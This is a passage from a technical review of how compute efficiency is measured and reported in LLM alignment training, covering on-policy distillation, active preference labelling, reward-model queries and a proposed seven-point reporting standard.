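The teacher does not have to run during training. In *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), the student generates one response to each prompt after SFT, the teacher scores all the responses once, and training then uses the stored scores. For an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, this cut the distillation stage from 120 GPU-hours to 30: 10 for generating responses, 4 for scoring and 16 for training. The student reached 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% for standard distillation and 63.7% after SFT alone.

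The saving in FLOPs is much smaller than 4-fold. Standard distillation ran for 150 steps of 256 responses, or 38,400 new responses. The precomputed version had about 17,000 mathematics prompts with one response each, so the trainer used each response a little more than twice. Both versions do the same $6N$ of training, so the FLOP saving comes only from generating and scoring fewer responses. If all responses are equally long, the total falls from about $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a factor of 1.5. The rest of the saving must come from using the GPUs better, mainly by no longer reserving some of them for the teacher.

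Wu and colleagues say the full pipeline takes 30 GPU-hours, but their breakdown leaves out SFT. They list SFT settings of 3,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. If every sequence is full, SFT takes about $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, 15 times as many as standard distillation. With SFT included, precomputing the scores saves about 2% of the FLOPs. At 400 teraFLOPs per second, a good speed for an H100, SFT would take about 210 GPU-hours, and the fourfold saving in GPU-hours would shrink to 1.4-fold. Generating the SFT responses with the 32-billion-parameter teacher would add more GPU-hours.

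Wu and colleagues found that both standard on-policy distillation and the version with precomputed teacher scores work best when the same teacher writes the SFT data and scores the responses. With SFT data from Qwen3-32B, switching to QwQ-32B for the scoring lowered AIME accuracy by 3.7 points in standard distillation and by 6.8 points with precomputed scores. A developer who wants a new teacher may therefore have to generate a new SFT dataset, which makes it harder to treat that dataset as free. Thinking Machines Lab's calculation of a 9-fold ratio assumes an existing dataset from another model, and Wu and colleagues cite that set-up as an example of mismatched teachers.

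*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports an even larger reduction in compute from stored responses. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student for 100 steps took 5.0 GPU-hours, compared with 56.8 for standard distillation. But cutting off responses at 4,000 tokens brought standard distillation down to 11.7 GPU-hours, which reduces the advantage from 11-fold to 2.3-fold. Comparing several teachers also takes less compute with stored responses, because the same responses can be reused and only the scores have to be recomputed.

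### Twelve times fewer samples

Ko and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of generated responses. Their method, REOPOLD, limits how much a single token can influence the update, because the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages accounted for over 95% of the update's estimated strength. Later in training, it learns only from tokens where the student is uncertain. After 600 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter student matched ProRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning for 2,000 steps. Ko and colleagues report that the student was more than 6.7 times as efficient as ProRL in generated responses, and more than 12 times as efficient as two other published models.

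A response takes about 2.2 times as much compute in REOPOLD as in reinforcement learning, because a 7-billion-parameter teacher has to score it. This ratio assumes $8N$ FLOPs per token for the student and $2N$ for the teacher, where $N$ is each model's own parameter count. The FLOPs and time figures below are estimates that assume equally long responses and otherwise equal systems.

| Unit | REOPOLD's advantage over ProRL |
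|---|---|
| Training steps | 3.3 |
| Generated responses | over 6.7 |
| FLOPs | about 3 |
| Wall-clock time | about 6 |

REOPOLD leads in every unit, but its lead in FLOPs is less than half its lead in samples. Each of its 600 steps updates the weights four times, so it takes 2,400 optimizer steps. None of these units includes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Ko and colleagues also ran GRPO for 300 steps from the same student. GRPO averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.4% for standard distillation and 57.1% for REOPOLD. This is better evidence for the method itself than a comparison with models that other groups trained on other data, although GRPO might have improved further with more steps.

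### When a stronger teacher makes the student worse

An efficiency ratio assumes that both methods reach the target. In Ma's experiments, two teachers that scored more than twice as high as the one trained with reinforcement learning lowered the student's score from 7.10 to below 4. Ko and colleagues saw a student fall from 44.4% to 35.1% under standard distillation from a teacher in another model family, while REOPOLD raised it to 47.0%. For such a pair of models, standard distillation does not reach any target above the student's starting score, so no efficiency ratio can be calculated in any unit.

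*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two conditions matter for on-policy distillation. The teacher and student must reason in similar ways, which shows in how much their most likely next tokens overlap, and the teacher must know something that the student's earlier training did not cover. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning lost its gains when the researchers distilled its earlier version back into it. It also lost them when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

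Li and colleagues could fix some failing runs by doing SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation. That helps explain why Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab, which both started from a checkpoint trained this way, got good results. It also means that for some pairs of models, the compute needed for distillation includes the SFT run.

The broadest comparison at equal FLOPs favours reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues varied the student, teacher, data and settings, and found that with ready-made teachers, GRPO generally outperformed distillation when both had the same number of responses per prompt. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% after $0.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after $45.7 \times 10^{18}$. Starting from an SFT checkpoint did not change this ranking. However, with a single response per prompt and eight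 times as many updates, distillation beat GRPO in mathematics at equal FLOPs, though not on code or mixed data.

Part of the problem was that the students' responses kept getting longer until they hit the limit, so every step took more compute. A simple mismatch between student and teacher can cause this. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), the two used different special tokens to end a response, so the student learned not to stop. Matching the tokens cut the share of responses that hit the limit from 95% to 25% and the average validation length from 7,234 tokens to under 4,000. The student, teacher and dataset closely resembled some of those that Liu and colleagues used, so the same mismatch may have added to distillation's FLOPs in their experiments.

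Almost all of this evidence concerns mathematics and code. The experiment closest to alignment training is Thinking Machines Lab's third, on an assistant for internal company documents. Training on the documents had lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model, which the developers already had, raised that score to 83% and improved the model's knowledge of the documents from 36% to 41%. This shows that distillation can restore trained behaviour, but Thinking Machines Lab reports neither the compute used nor an RLHF run for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much compute distillation saves.

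## Counting reward-model queries and preference labels

A reward-model query takes one forward pass, whereas a preference label requires a person's time or a fee for a judge model. Papers use the word "query" for both. For instance, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to minimise "queries to human labelers". The two counts can move in opposite directions because a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score any number of responses.

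### Ten times fewer labels but more queries

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with several versions of RLHF at Google DeepMind. The offline version collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, then trains a reward model and finally the policy. The most label-efficient version updates both models after every 64 labels. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks on top of the reward model each estimate the rewards. The labeller receives the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across these networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this exploration method matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

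The descriptions of the two methods allow a rough count of the other units. For each label, offline RLHF generates two responses for the comparison and two more for training the policy, and the reward model scores the second two. Exploration generates 16 responses for the comparison and another 16 to a second prompt used only for training. Scoring each of these once takes 32 queries, and scoring the first 16 again after the reward model's update brings the total to 48.

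| Estimated total | Offline RLHF | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Rollouts | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Reward-model queries | 400,000 | 640,000 to 960,000 |
| FLOPs, with $L$ tokens per response | $8.0NL$ million | $4.1NL$ to $4.7NL$ million |

The FLOPs row assumes equally long responses, models of equal size and one training pass over the data. Exploration uses a tenth of the labels and about half the FLOPs, but 1.6 to 2.4 times as many reward-model queries. Because it makes 16 to 24 times as many queries per label, it would have to reduce labels at least 16-fold to reduce queries too.

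Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with 1 million labels matching offline RLHF on 1 billion. That is 5,000 times as many labels as the offline experiment used. They extrapolate by fitting each method's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The saving grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million only if exploration's exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of only about 230-fold at 1 million labels.

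In this experiment, the preference labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, instead of from people. The reward model scored both responses, and the winner was drawn at random according to the resulting probability. Each label therefore took two queries to the reward model, which also judged the trained policies.

### What it takes to choose informative pairs

The idea of choosing pairs for labelling is older. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, represent each response by a vector $\phi$ taken from a language model. For a pair with difference $z = \phi(y) - \phi(y')$, they measure uncertainty by

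$$\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already labelled, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A pair scores highly if it differs in a direction that the earlier labels have barely covered.

In a test on film reviews with GPT-2, the reward model was more accurate when trained on labels for 250 selected pairs (5% of a pool of 5,000) than on labels for 2,000 randomly chosen pairs (40%). Selecting the 250 pairs requires encoding all 10,000 responses in the pool, whereas random selection requires encoding only the 4,000 responses it uses. The method therefore needs an eighth of the labels but 2.5 times as many encoding passes. This is an excellent trade when humans provide the labels, because encoding a review with a model as small as GPT-2 takes almost no compute.

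A second test used dialogue data and a 2-billion-parameter model. With 2,000 labels each, the policy trained on selected pairs beat the one trained on random pairs 60% to 40%. To show why careful selection matters, Das and colleagues had filled more than half of the pool with pairs whose responses were close in quality, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

The extra compute is larger in newer pipelines that generate many candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects answers to every prompt from 30 open models, estimates each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and sends two answers to an AI judge. Its two new selection rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs produced better models than DPO on 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Reward-model training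 needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The saving in labels is therefore at least 6-fold for DPO but only about 1.5-fold for reward models.

Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU-hours for generating all the responses to about 60,000 prompts, 600 for judging them and 32 for the selection loop. They judged every response in advance to compare many selection rules. In normal use, only two responses per prompt would need judging, and with random selection, only two would need generating. Scaling their figures to match gives the following estimates.

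| GPU-hours | Random pairs, 60,000 prompts | Selected pairs, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 40 | 100 |
| Selecting pairs | 0 | 5 |
| Judging | 40 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 112 |

Selecting pairs uses a sixth of the labels but 40% more GPU-hours, although training DPO on fewer pairs offsets part of the extra compute. If 5,000 prompts are enough, the total falls to 56 GPU-hours, and selection uses both fewer labels and fewer GPU-hours.

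Whether the larger run is worthwhile depends on what a label costs. Leaving out the judge, selection takes 65 more GPU-hours and saves 50,000 labels, which is about 5 seconds of GPU time per label saved. By the same figures, the AI judge needs only about 2.4 seconds per label, too little to justify the extra generation. A person needs far longer to read two responses, and at ordinary wages that time costs much more than 5 seconds on a GPU.

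Generating fewer candidates would reduce the extra compute. With only the five largest and five smallest models, DPO on the selected pairs still raised the average benchmark score by 0.090, compared with 0.112 for all 30 models.

### The same label can be worth more to one method than another

Some selection rules did worse than choosing pairs at random. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. With DPO, it raised the average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Yet Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold saving with nearly the same rule.

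The difference probably comes from how the labels were used. Asghari and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which then scored many new responses for the policy. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The pairs that InfoMax chose mostly came from small, erratic models, so even the better response was often mediocre. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, InfoMax did slightly better than random selection, but the gap was within the noise.

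The DeltaQwen rule needs no preference labels because it treats a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It gave the best DPO result on these prompts, with a gain of 0.137. But a reward model trained on its pairs gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, while random pairs gave 0.278. Ranking methods only by how few labels they need would put DeltaQwen first for both DPO and reward-model training.

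All these experiments used simulated labels, which is a weakness. Das and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and an existing reward model, and Melikidze and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also used a proxy annotator, and mainly measured reward-model accuracy rather than the quality of a trained policy. People may take longer over close pairs and disagree about them more often, so a rule that favours such pairs could reduce the number of labels but raise the cost of each one.

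### An equal number of queries of unequal value

Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, hold the total number of queries constant but vary the kind. Their experiment predicts how much money Kickstarter crowdfunding projects will raise relative to their goals, and doesn't train a language model. An ordinary label is the known result of one campaign. In a comparison, a simulated expert judges which of two sets of predictions is more accurate. One method uses all $N$ queries for ordinary labels, while the other uses 90% for labels and 10% for comparisons. Each method's score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in results that the model explains, which can be negative for very poor predictions.

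| Total queries | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 |

Comparisons raised the score when labels were scarce, made no difference at 250 queries and lowered the score at 500. The table shows results for the more reliable of two simulated experts, but scores with the less reliable one were almost the same.

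Counting a comparison as one label is a choice, and Cao and Bayati note that comparisons are typically cheaper. At 500 queries, however, even free comparisons would bring little benefit. Interpolating between the published scores for 300 and 500 labels gives about 0.231 for a model with 450 labels and no comparisons, so the 50 comparisons added about 0.003. At 100 queries, ten comparisons were clearly worth more than the ten labels they replaced.

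The method of learning from comparisons also mattered. With 100 queries, a DPO-style fit to passively chosen comparisons scored −0.019, worse than using labels alone. The same fit to actively chosen comparisons scored 0.042, still below the 0.062 of the full active method. The simulated expert had an unusual advantage because its judgements came from a model trained on all 56,818 campaigns in the training set, and the query budget doesn't include those labels.

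### How much of a run goes into scoring

Reward-model queries matter most when the reward model is larger than the policy. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the FLOPs of a GRPO run into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{generation}} + C_{\text{update}} + C_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{C_{\text{update}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

The update fraction $\rho$ is the share of compute used to update the policy's weights. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with LoRA and varied the number of updates, the sizes of the LoRA matrices and the model, and the kind of reward. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the best observed $\rho$ was about 0.72 when simple rules computed the reward and about 0.44 with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution.

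This looks as if a process reward model calls for less learning and more feedback, but Wilhelm and Kao warn against that reading, and their own formula shows why. Let the policy have $N$ parameters and the reward model $R$. With the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for training, and one update on each rollout,

$$\rho = \frac{6fN}{2N + 2R + 6fN}$$

The factor $f$, about 0.86, accounts for the part of the update's compute that LoRA saves. When rules replace the reward model, $R$ is zero and $\rho$ is 0.72. When $N$ is 3 billion and $R$ is 7 billion, $\rho$ is 0.44. The formula reproduces both published values without using any data on which runs learned best.

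In both cases, the trainer spends about 2.6 times as much compute on updates as on generation. The process reward model takes 39% of the total compute, so a fixed FLOP budget covers about 40% fewer rollouts and updates when one is used.

Under these assumptions, $\rho$ could hardly have varied between runs with the same policy and reward. More steps increase generation and updates by the same proportion, and even a LoRA adapter a tenth the size of the model would raise $\rho$ only from 0.718 to 0.722. If all the runs had nearly the same $\rho$, the "best observed" value is little help in deciding how to divide a budget. Wilhelm and Kao's check of their fitted curves supports this, since predicting the average reward gave lower errors than any curve based on $\rho$.

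They found that the best setting depends on the evaluation. The setting with the most updates usually had the highest accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. But a middle setting did best when a shared judge evaluated the reasoning process, scoring 0.761 with the process reward model, compared with 0.746 for the setting with the most updates.

These differences are small, and the study used one model family and few seeds. Its best accuracies for the five kinds of reward ranged from 0.698 to 0.714 on 500 questions, with a standard error of about 0.02. The results can't show that the larger reward model justified its compute. They do support the recommendation to report generation, updates and reward evaluation separately, because two runs with equal total FLOPs may include very different amounts of training.

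Scoring can take an even larger share of wall-clock time. In *Silence the Judge* (2026), GPT-4o scored the responses over the internet, with a limit of two requests per second and a delay of one to two minutes per call. At that rate, scoring 1,024 responses takes more than eight minutes, however fast the trainer's GPUs are. Waiting for GPT-4o's scores took 58% to 63% of training time, and replacing GPT-4o with a reward computed from the policy's own internal states made training about twice as fast. Saving queries saves little time when scoring is a small part of each step. In distillation, *BAS-OPD* (2026) reports 75% fewer teacher-scoring calls but only about 10% less step time.

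### When training becomes cheaper than best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training but makes $n$ reward-model queries for every answer. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives these repeated queries as the reason for distilling best-of-n into the policy. A trained policy generates one response without querying the reward model.

The break-even point is the one-time cost divided by the saving per use, a calculation that *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies to collecting demonstrations from a teacher. Suppose responses have $L$ tokens and the reward model is as large as the policy. Best-of-n then takes $4nNL$ FLOPs per answer and the trained policy takes $2NL$. If training takes $C_{\text{train}}$, it becomes cheaper after

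$$M^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{(4n-2)\,NL}$$

answers. A training run with $T$ rollouts takes $12TNL$ FLOPs with RLOO and $20TNL$ with PPO, so $M^*$ is $6T/(2n-1)$ for RLOO and $10T/(2n-1)$ for PPO. If we count reward-model queries instead, training uses $T$ and best-of-n uses $n$ per answer, which gives a break-even point of $T/n$. The following table assumes 100,000 rollouts.

| Answers served before training is cheaper | $n = 4$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 64$ |
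|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, in FLOPs | 85,700 | 19,400 | 4,700 |
| PPO, in FLOPs | 142,900 | 32,300 | 7,900 |
| Either method, in reward-model queries | 25,000 | 6,250 | 1,560 |

A public chatbot would quickly pass any of these numbers, but a research prototype might never reach them. Counting queries favours training by a factor of three to six because it leaves out the policy updates.

Stopping weak candidates early reduces the compute that best-of-n needs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Speculative Rejection, which does this while still selecting high-reward responses. If early stopping halved the compute per answer, the break-even point for RLOO at $n = 16$ would rise from 19,400 answers to 40,000. Tuning also raises the break-even point, since five training runs to find good settings use five times as much compute as one. Replacing the model often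 raises it too, because each new version has to be trained again.

The calculation assumes that the trained policy is as good as best-of-n, and whether that holds depends on how reliable the scores are. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned grade-school mathematics with GRPO. When 10% of the correct-or-incorrect rewards were flipped at random, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from error-free rewards. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but not when best-of-n chooses a single answer. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and the checker is wrong 10% of the time, only 69% of the responses marked correct are correct, and a larger $n$ can't raise that figure. With an error-free checker, best-of-32 would almost always succeed.

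Some methods use both training and best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a policy to do well when best-of-n selects from its responses, for example by making them more varied. Such a system uses compute both for training and for generating $n$ responses per answer, so it always uses more than plain best-of-n with the same $n$. It can save compute only if training allows a smaller $n$.

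### When to charge for the reward model

Training the reward model takes $12NL$ FLOPs per preference pair per epoch. Whether to include this compute depends on the methods being compared. PPO, RLOO and best-of-n can all use the same reward model, so its training adds the same amount to each total and can't change their ranking.

DPO needs the same preference labels as RLOO and PPO but no reward model, so the comparison depends on whether the reward model's compute is counted. Suppose DPO makes one pass over 60,000 labelled pairs, and RLOO or PPO generates 100,000 rollouts. The table gives each method's FLOPs as a multiple of DPO's.

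| Reward-model training | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| Shared by ten runs | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Counted in full | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Each run's compute total should include its share of the reward model's training, as with a teacher in distillation. If the developer would train a reward model anyway, say to choose between DPO checkpoints, then DPO's total should include a share too. The same reasoning applies when comparing best-of-n with DPO, where only best-of-n needs the reward model. With these 60,000 pairs and $n = 16$, DPO uses less total compute than best-of-n after about 3,900 answers if the reward model's training is counted, and after about 15,500 if it isn't.

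A reward model downloaded from elsewhere adds no training compute to the run, but it was trained on other people's preference labels. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proposes using such models, even when they only partly match the preferences in question, to reduce the number of new human labels. A paper that does this can fairly report fewer new labels, but it can't claim that the policy learned from fewer labels in total unless it also counts those used to train the downloaded model. The exploration method of Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, trains the reward model throughout the run, so the compute for that training counts toward the run's total.

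## A reporting standard for efficiency claims

Readers can correct many of the comparisons above themselves if the paper lists enough numbers to convert one unit into another. Papers often omit these numbers. Researchers have proposed reporting rules for machine learning since at least 2019, but those rules mostly assume a fixed dataset, so alignment training needs some additional rules.

### What earlier proposals ask for

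Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, start from a simple formula for the cost of a published result:

$$\text{Cost} \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

"Green AI" treats the compute behind a result as proportional to $E \cdot D \cdot H$, where $E$ is the compute needed to process one example, $D$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the number of experiments run to tune the settings. It recommends that papers report the total FLOPs behind a result, including every tuning run. It favors FLOPs over running time, electricity use and carbon emissions because those vary with the hardware or the local power supply, but acknowledges that two implementations of one model can do very different amounts of work. In alignment training, $D$ is also hard to define, because a policy that generates its own responses has no fixed number of examples and the trainer may discard some of them.

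Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, deal with $H$. The best of 50 tuning runs will usually look better than the best of five, even if the method is the same. If a researcher has tried settings at random and recorded each run's validation score, the expected best score from $n$ runs is

$$\sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big]$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of recorded runs that satisfy the condition. The calculation needs no further training. In one of their tests, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to 10 tuning runs and a neural network had the higher one beyond that. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference, and none reported everything on their list of recommended items.

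Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased, tends to be too low and gives poor confidence intervals, and they derived an unbiased alternative. But when Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The curve is therefore still useful for comparing methods, though its error bands deserve less trust.

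AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, measures the time each algorithm needs to reach a fixed validation score on fixed hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it and says researchers who use it outside the competition should publish the raw times as well as the combined score. Its main contribution is two sets of rules for tuning. Under the first, entrants submit a range of settings and the organisers sample from it. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how they do this in five separate studies and take the median of the best times from each study. Under the second, an algorithm gets no outside tuning, and any time it spends trying out settings counts towards its result.

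Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the newest results under the second set in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They tested 13 entries on nine tasks, and Muon, a recent optimizer, came sixth. When they made every target 12% easier, Muon came first, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets. Easing the targets by the same percentage also saves much more time on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline algorithm needed 5% of its original time on one task and 75% on another.

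More recent guidance hasn't settled what to count. A 2025 systematic review, also titled *Green AI*, found that studies still differ on scope, cost boundaries and the disclosure of uncertainty. Each of the three older proposals also puts one unit first (FLOPs, tuning runs or time), so they are open to the problem Dehghani and colleagues described, in which the ranking depends on the unit chosen.

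### Seven requirements

A reporting standard for alignment training can combine the tuning budget from *Show Your Work* with the fixed targets from AlgoPerf, and require several units of comparison instead of one.

1. Name the unit in the claim itself. "Reaches 50% in half the optimizer steps" tells readers what the researchers measured, while "twice as efficient" invites them to assume a saving in compute. DAPO's claim about steps was accurate, but its step count left out every discarded rollout.

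2. Publish a table of resources for every method in the comparison. It should list optimizer steps, epochs, responses generated, responses kept, tokens, FLOPs by component (as Wilhelm and Kao also recommend), GPU-hours with the type and number of GPUs, wall-clock time, reward-model queries and preference labels. Itemised FLOPs show which passes a paper counted. For GRPO, that choice alone can change the total by half.

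3. Show the whole learning curve, and give the cost of reaching at least two targets. A single target can favour either method when the curves cross, as they did for GAPO and SimPO. Researchers should choose the targets before the runs, and at least one should lie where the baseline is still improving, because cost ratios are unstable on a plateau.

4. Give the baseline a matched budget in at least two units, chosen so that matching one doesn't automatically match the other. If both methods draw 16 responses for each of 512 prompts, equal steps already mean equal responses. Steps and GPU-hours would be a better pair. The baseline also needs a learning-rate schedule that fits each budget, which GAPO's half-epoch checkpoint lacked.

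5. List the costs left out, with an estimate where possible. These may include a teacher, a reward model, an earlier SFT run, a purchased dataset or failed runs. In the Thinking Machines Lab comparison, adding the shared SFT run reduced a 30-fold advantage to about 4-fold.

6. Report the tuning runs and seeds for each method, and a range for the efficiency ratio. Without the tuning runs, a carefully tuned new method can beat a neglected baseline and the paper will credit the algorithm.

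7. Use "more efficient" without a qualifier only for a method that is ahead in every unit in the table, ignoring units in which both methods use nothing. Otherwise authors can pick the one favourable row.

The seventh requirement is strict: an asynchronous run that saves time but no FLOPs can be called "faster" but not simply "more efficient". Online DPO can never be called "more efficient" than offline DPO without a qualifier, because offline DPO generates no responses during training. Authors can still claim the advantage they measured.

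### How to put a range on a ratio

Efficiency ratios multiply, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs at which individual seeds of two methods reach a target, B's cost relative to A's is $R$, with

$$\log R = \overline{\log c_B} - \overline{\log c_A}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{k_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{k_B}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and $k$ the number of seeds.

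In an invented example with three seeds per method, method A reaches the target after 80, 100 and 125 GPU-hours and method B after 160, 200 and 250. B takes twice as many GPU-hours on average, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.3. Three seeds are enough to show that A is faster here, but hardly enough to show that it is twice as fast. With ten seeds per method and the same spread, the interval would run from 1.6 to 2.5.

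Some seeds may never reach the target. Leaving them out would make an unstable method look more efficient than it is, so the paper should state how many seeds succeeded. AlgoPerf assigns failed attempts an infinite time, which serves the same purpose.

### Two papers measured against the standard

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) proposes PROGRS, which adds a process reward model to GRPO training on mathematics. Its main claim is better accuracy with fewer rollouts than DAPO. *HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HeaPA, which changes the supply of prompts and keeps the update rule the same. HeaPA favours questions the policy sometimes gets right. The policy also writes new questions by changing the numbers in old ones, and another model, GPT-5-nano, supplies the answers.

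| Entry in the standard | PROGRS | HeaPA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | not reported | 1,000 with GRPO, 500 with DAPO |
| Epochs | not reported | about 37 or 5.5 for the GRPO baseline, depending on the dataset (calculated) |
| Responses | 4 or 8 per prompt, against 8 or 16 for DAPO; no total | 8.2 million kept per GRPO run (calculated) |
| Training tokens | not reported | not reported |
| FLOPs | not reported | total to one target, in a chart; no components |
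| GPU-hours and hardware | cluster named, no hours | 96 H200 GPUs, no hours |
| Wall-clock time | not reported | 2.1% more per step |
| Reward-model queries | total not reported | none |
| Labels | no new ones | 281,000 questions sent to GPT-5-nano |
| Cost to two targets | no | one target |
| Matched budget in two units | no | steps and responses, which match automatically |
| Excluded costs | process reward model named, not measured | answers from GPT-5-nano, 13.1% of training time |
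| Tuning runs | not reported | not reported |
| Seeds | ten, of unclear kind | three, for final scores only |
| Range for the ratio | no | no |

PROGRS reports token counts, but these measure the length of test answers, not the compute used in training. It is also unclear whether its ten seeds refer to training runs or evaluation runs. The paper evaluates with greedy decoding, which should give nearly the same answers every time, so ten different results suggest ten training runs. However, one caption attributes the spread to evaluation runs.

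Rezaei Ravari and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't fully account for running the process reward model, and that running it can make training take substantially more compute. The policy has 1.5 billion parameters and the process reward model has 7 billion. If generating and training take $8N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the policy's parameter count, and the reward model scores each response in one pass, PROGRS takes roughly 2.2 times as many FLOPs per response as DAPO. The table assumes equal numbers of steps, equally long responses and no discarded groups.

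| Method | Responses per prompt | FLOPs relative to DAPO-16 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-16 | 16 | 1 | 69.7% |
| DAPO-8 | 8 | 0.5 | 68.4% |
| PROGRS-8 | 8 | 1.08 | 74.9% |
| PROGRS-4 | 4 | 0.54 | 74.1% |

PROGRS-4 beats DAPO-16 on this benchmark with a quarter of the responses and a little over half the FLOPs, so it is more efficient by either measure. Compared with DAPO-8, PROGRS-4 uses half the responses but 8% more FLOPs.

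All of this depends on how the trainer runs the process reward model. According to the method section, a single pass over a response yields the scores for all its steps, but according to the efficiency section, scoring adds a forward pass at each reasoning step. If the trainer started again from the beginning for each of about 15 steps, the process reward model would process about eight times as many tokens as in a single pass, and PROGRS-4 would use 2.6 times as many FLOPs as DAPO-16. One line in a resource table stating how the trainer runs the model would resolve the discrepancy.

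By the same estimate, such a method with half as many responses uses fewer FLOPs only if the process reward model is less than four times the size of the policy. Here it is 4.7 times the size. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the same reward model, and there half the responses would take about 63% of the FLOPs. The accuracy results are less clear at that size, however, because one of the two DAPO baselines beat PROGRS-8 on three of the six benchmarks.

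HeaPA comes much closer to the standard. Wang and colleagues measure the FLOPs each method needs to first match ordinary GRPO's final score, for policies of four sizes, and HeaPA needs fewer at every size. But that score is the only target. If GRPO has levelled off by the end of its run, even a small lead in accuracy produces a large saving in FLOPs. A second, lower target would show whether HeaPA also learns faster early on.

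Counting GPT-5-nano's answers separately is good practice because readers can then add them back. An average HeaPA step takes 2.1% longer than a GRPO step, and GPT-5-nano runs for another 13.1% of the training time, so the total machine time per step is about 1.15 times GRPO's. HeaPA therefore saves machine time only if it reaches the target in fewer than 87% of the steps GRPO needs. Because GPT-5-nano runs in parallel, it adds expense without making the developer wait.

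Another of the paper's experiments measures how much the second model helps. A version of HeaPA that only writes questions with unchanged answers, and so needs no second model, averaged 51.0% after training on one dataset and 42.9% on the other. The full method averaged 51.1% and 44.0%, so the second model's answers made practically no difference on the first dataset.

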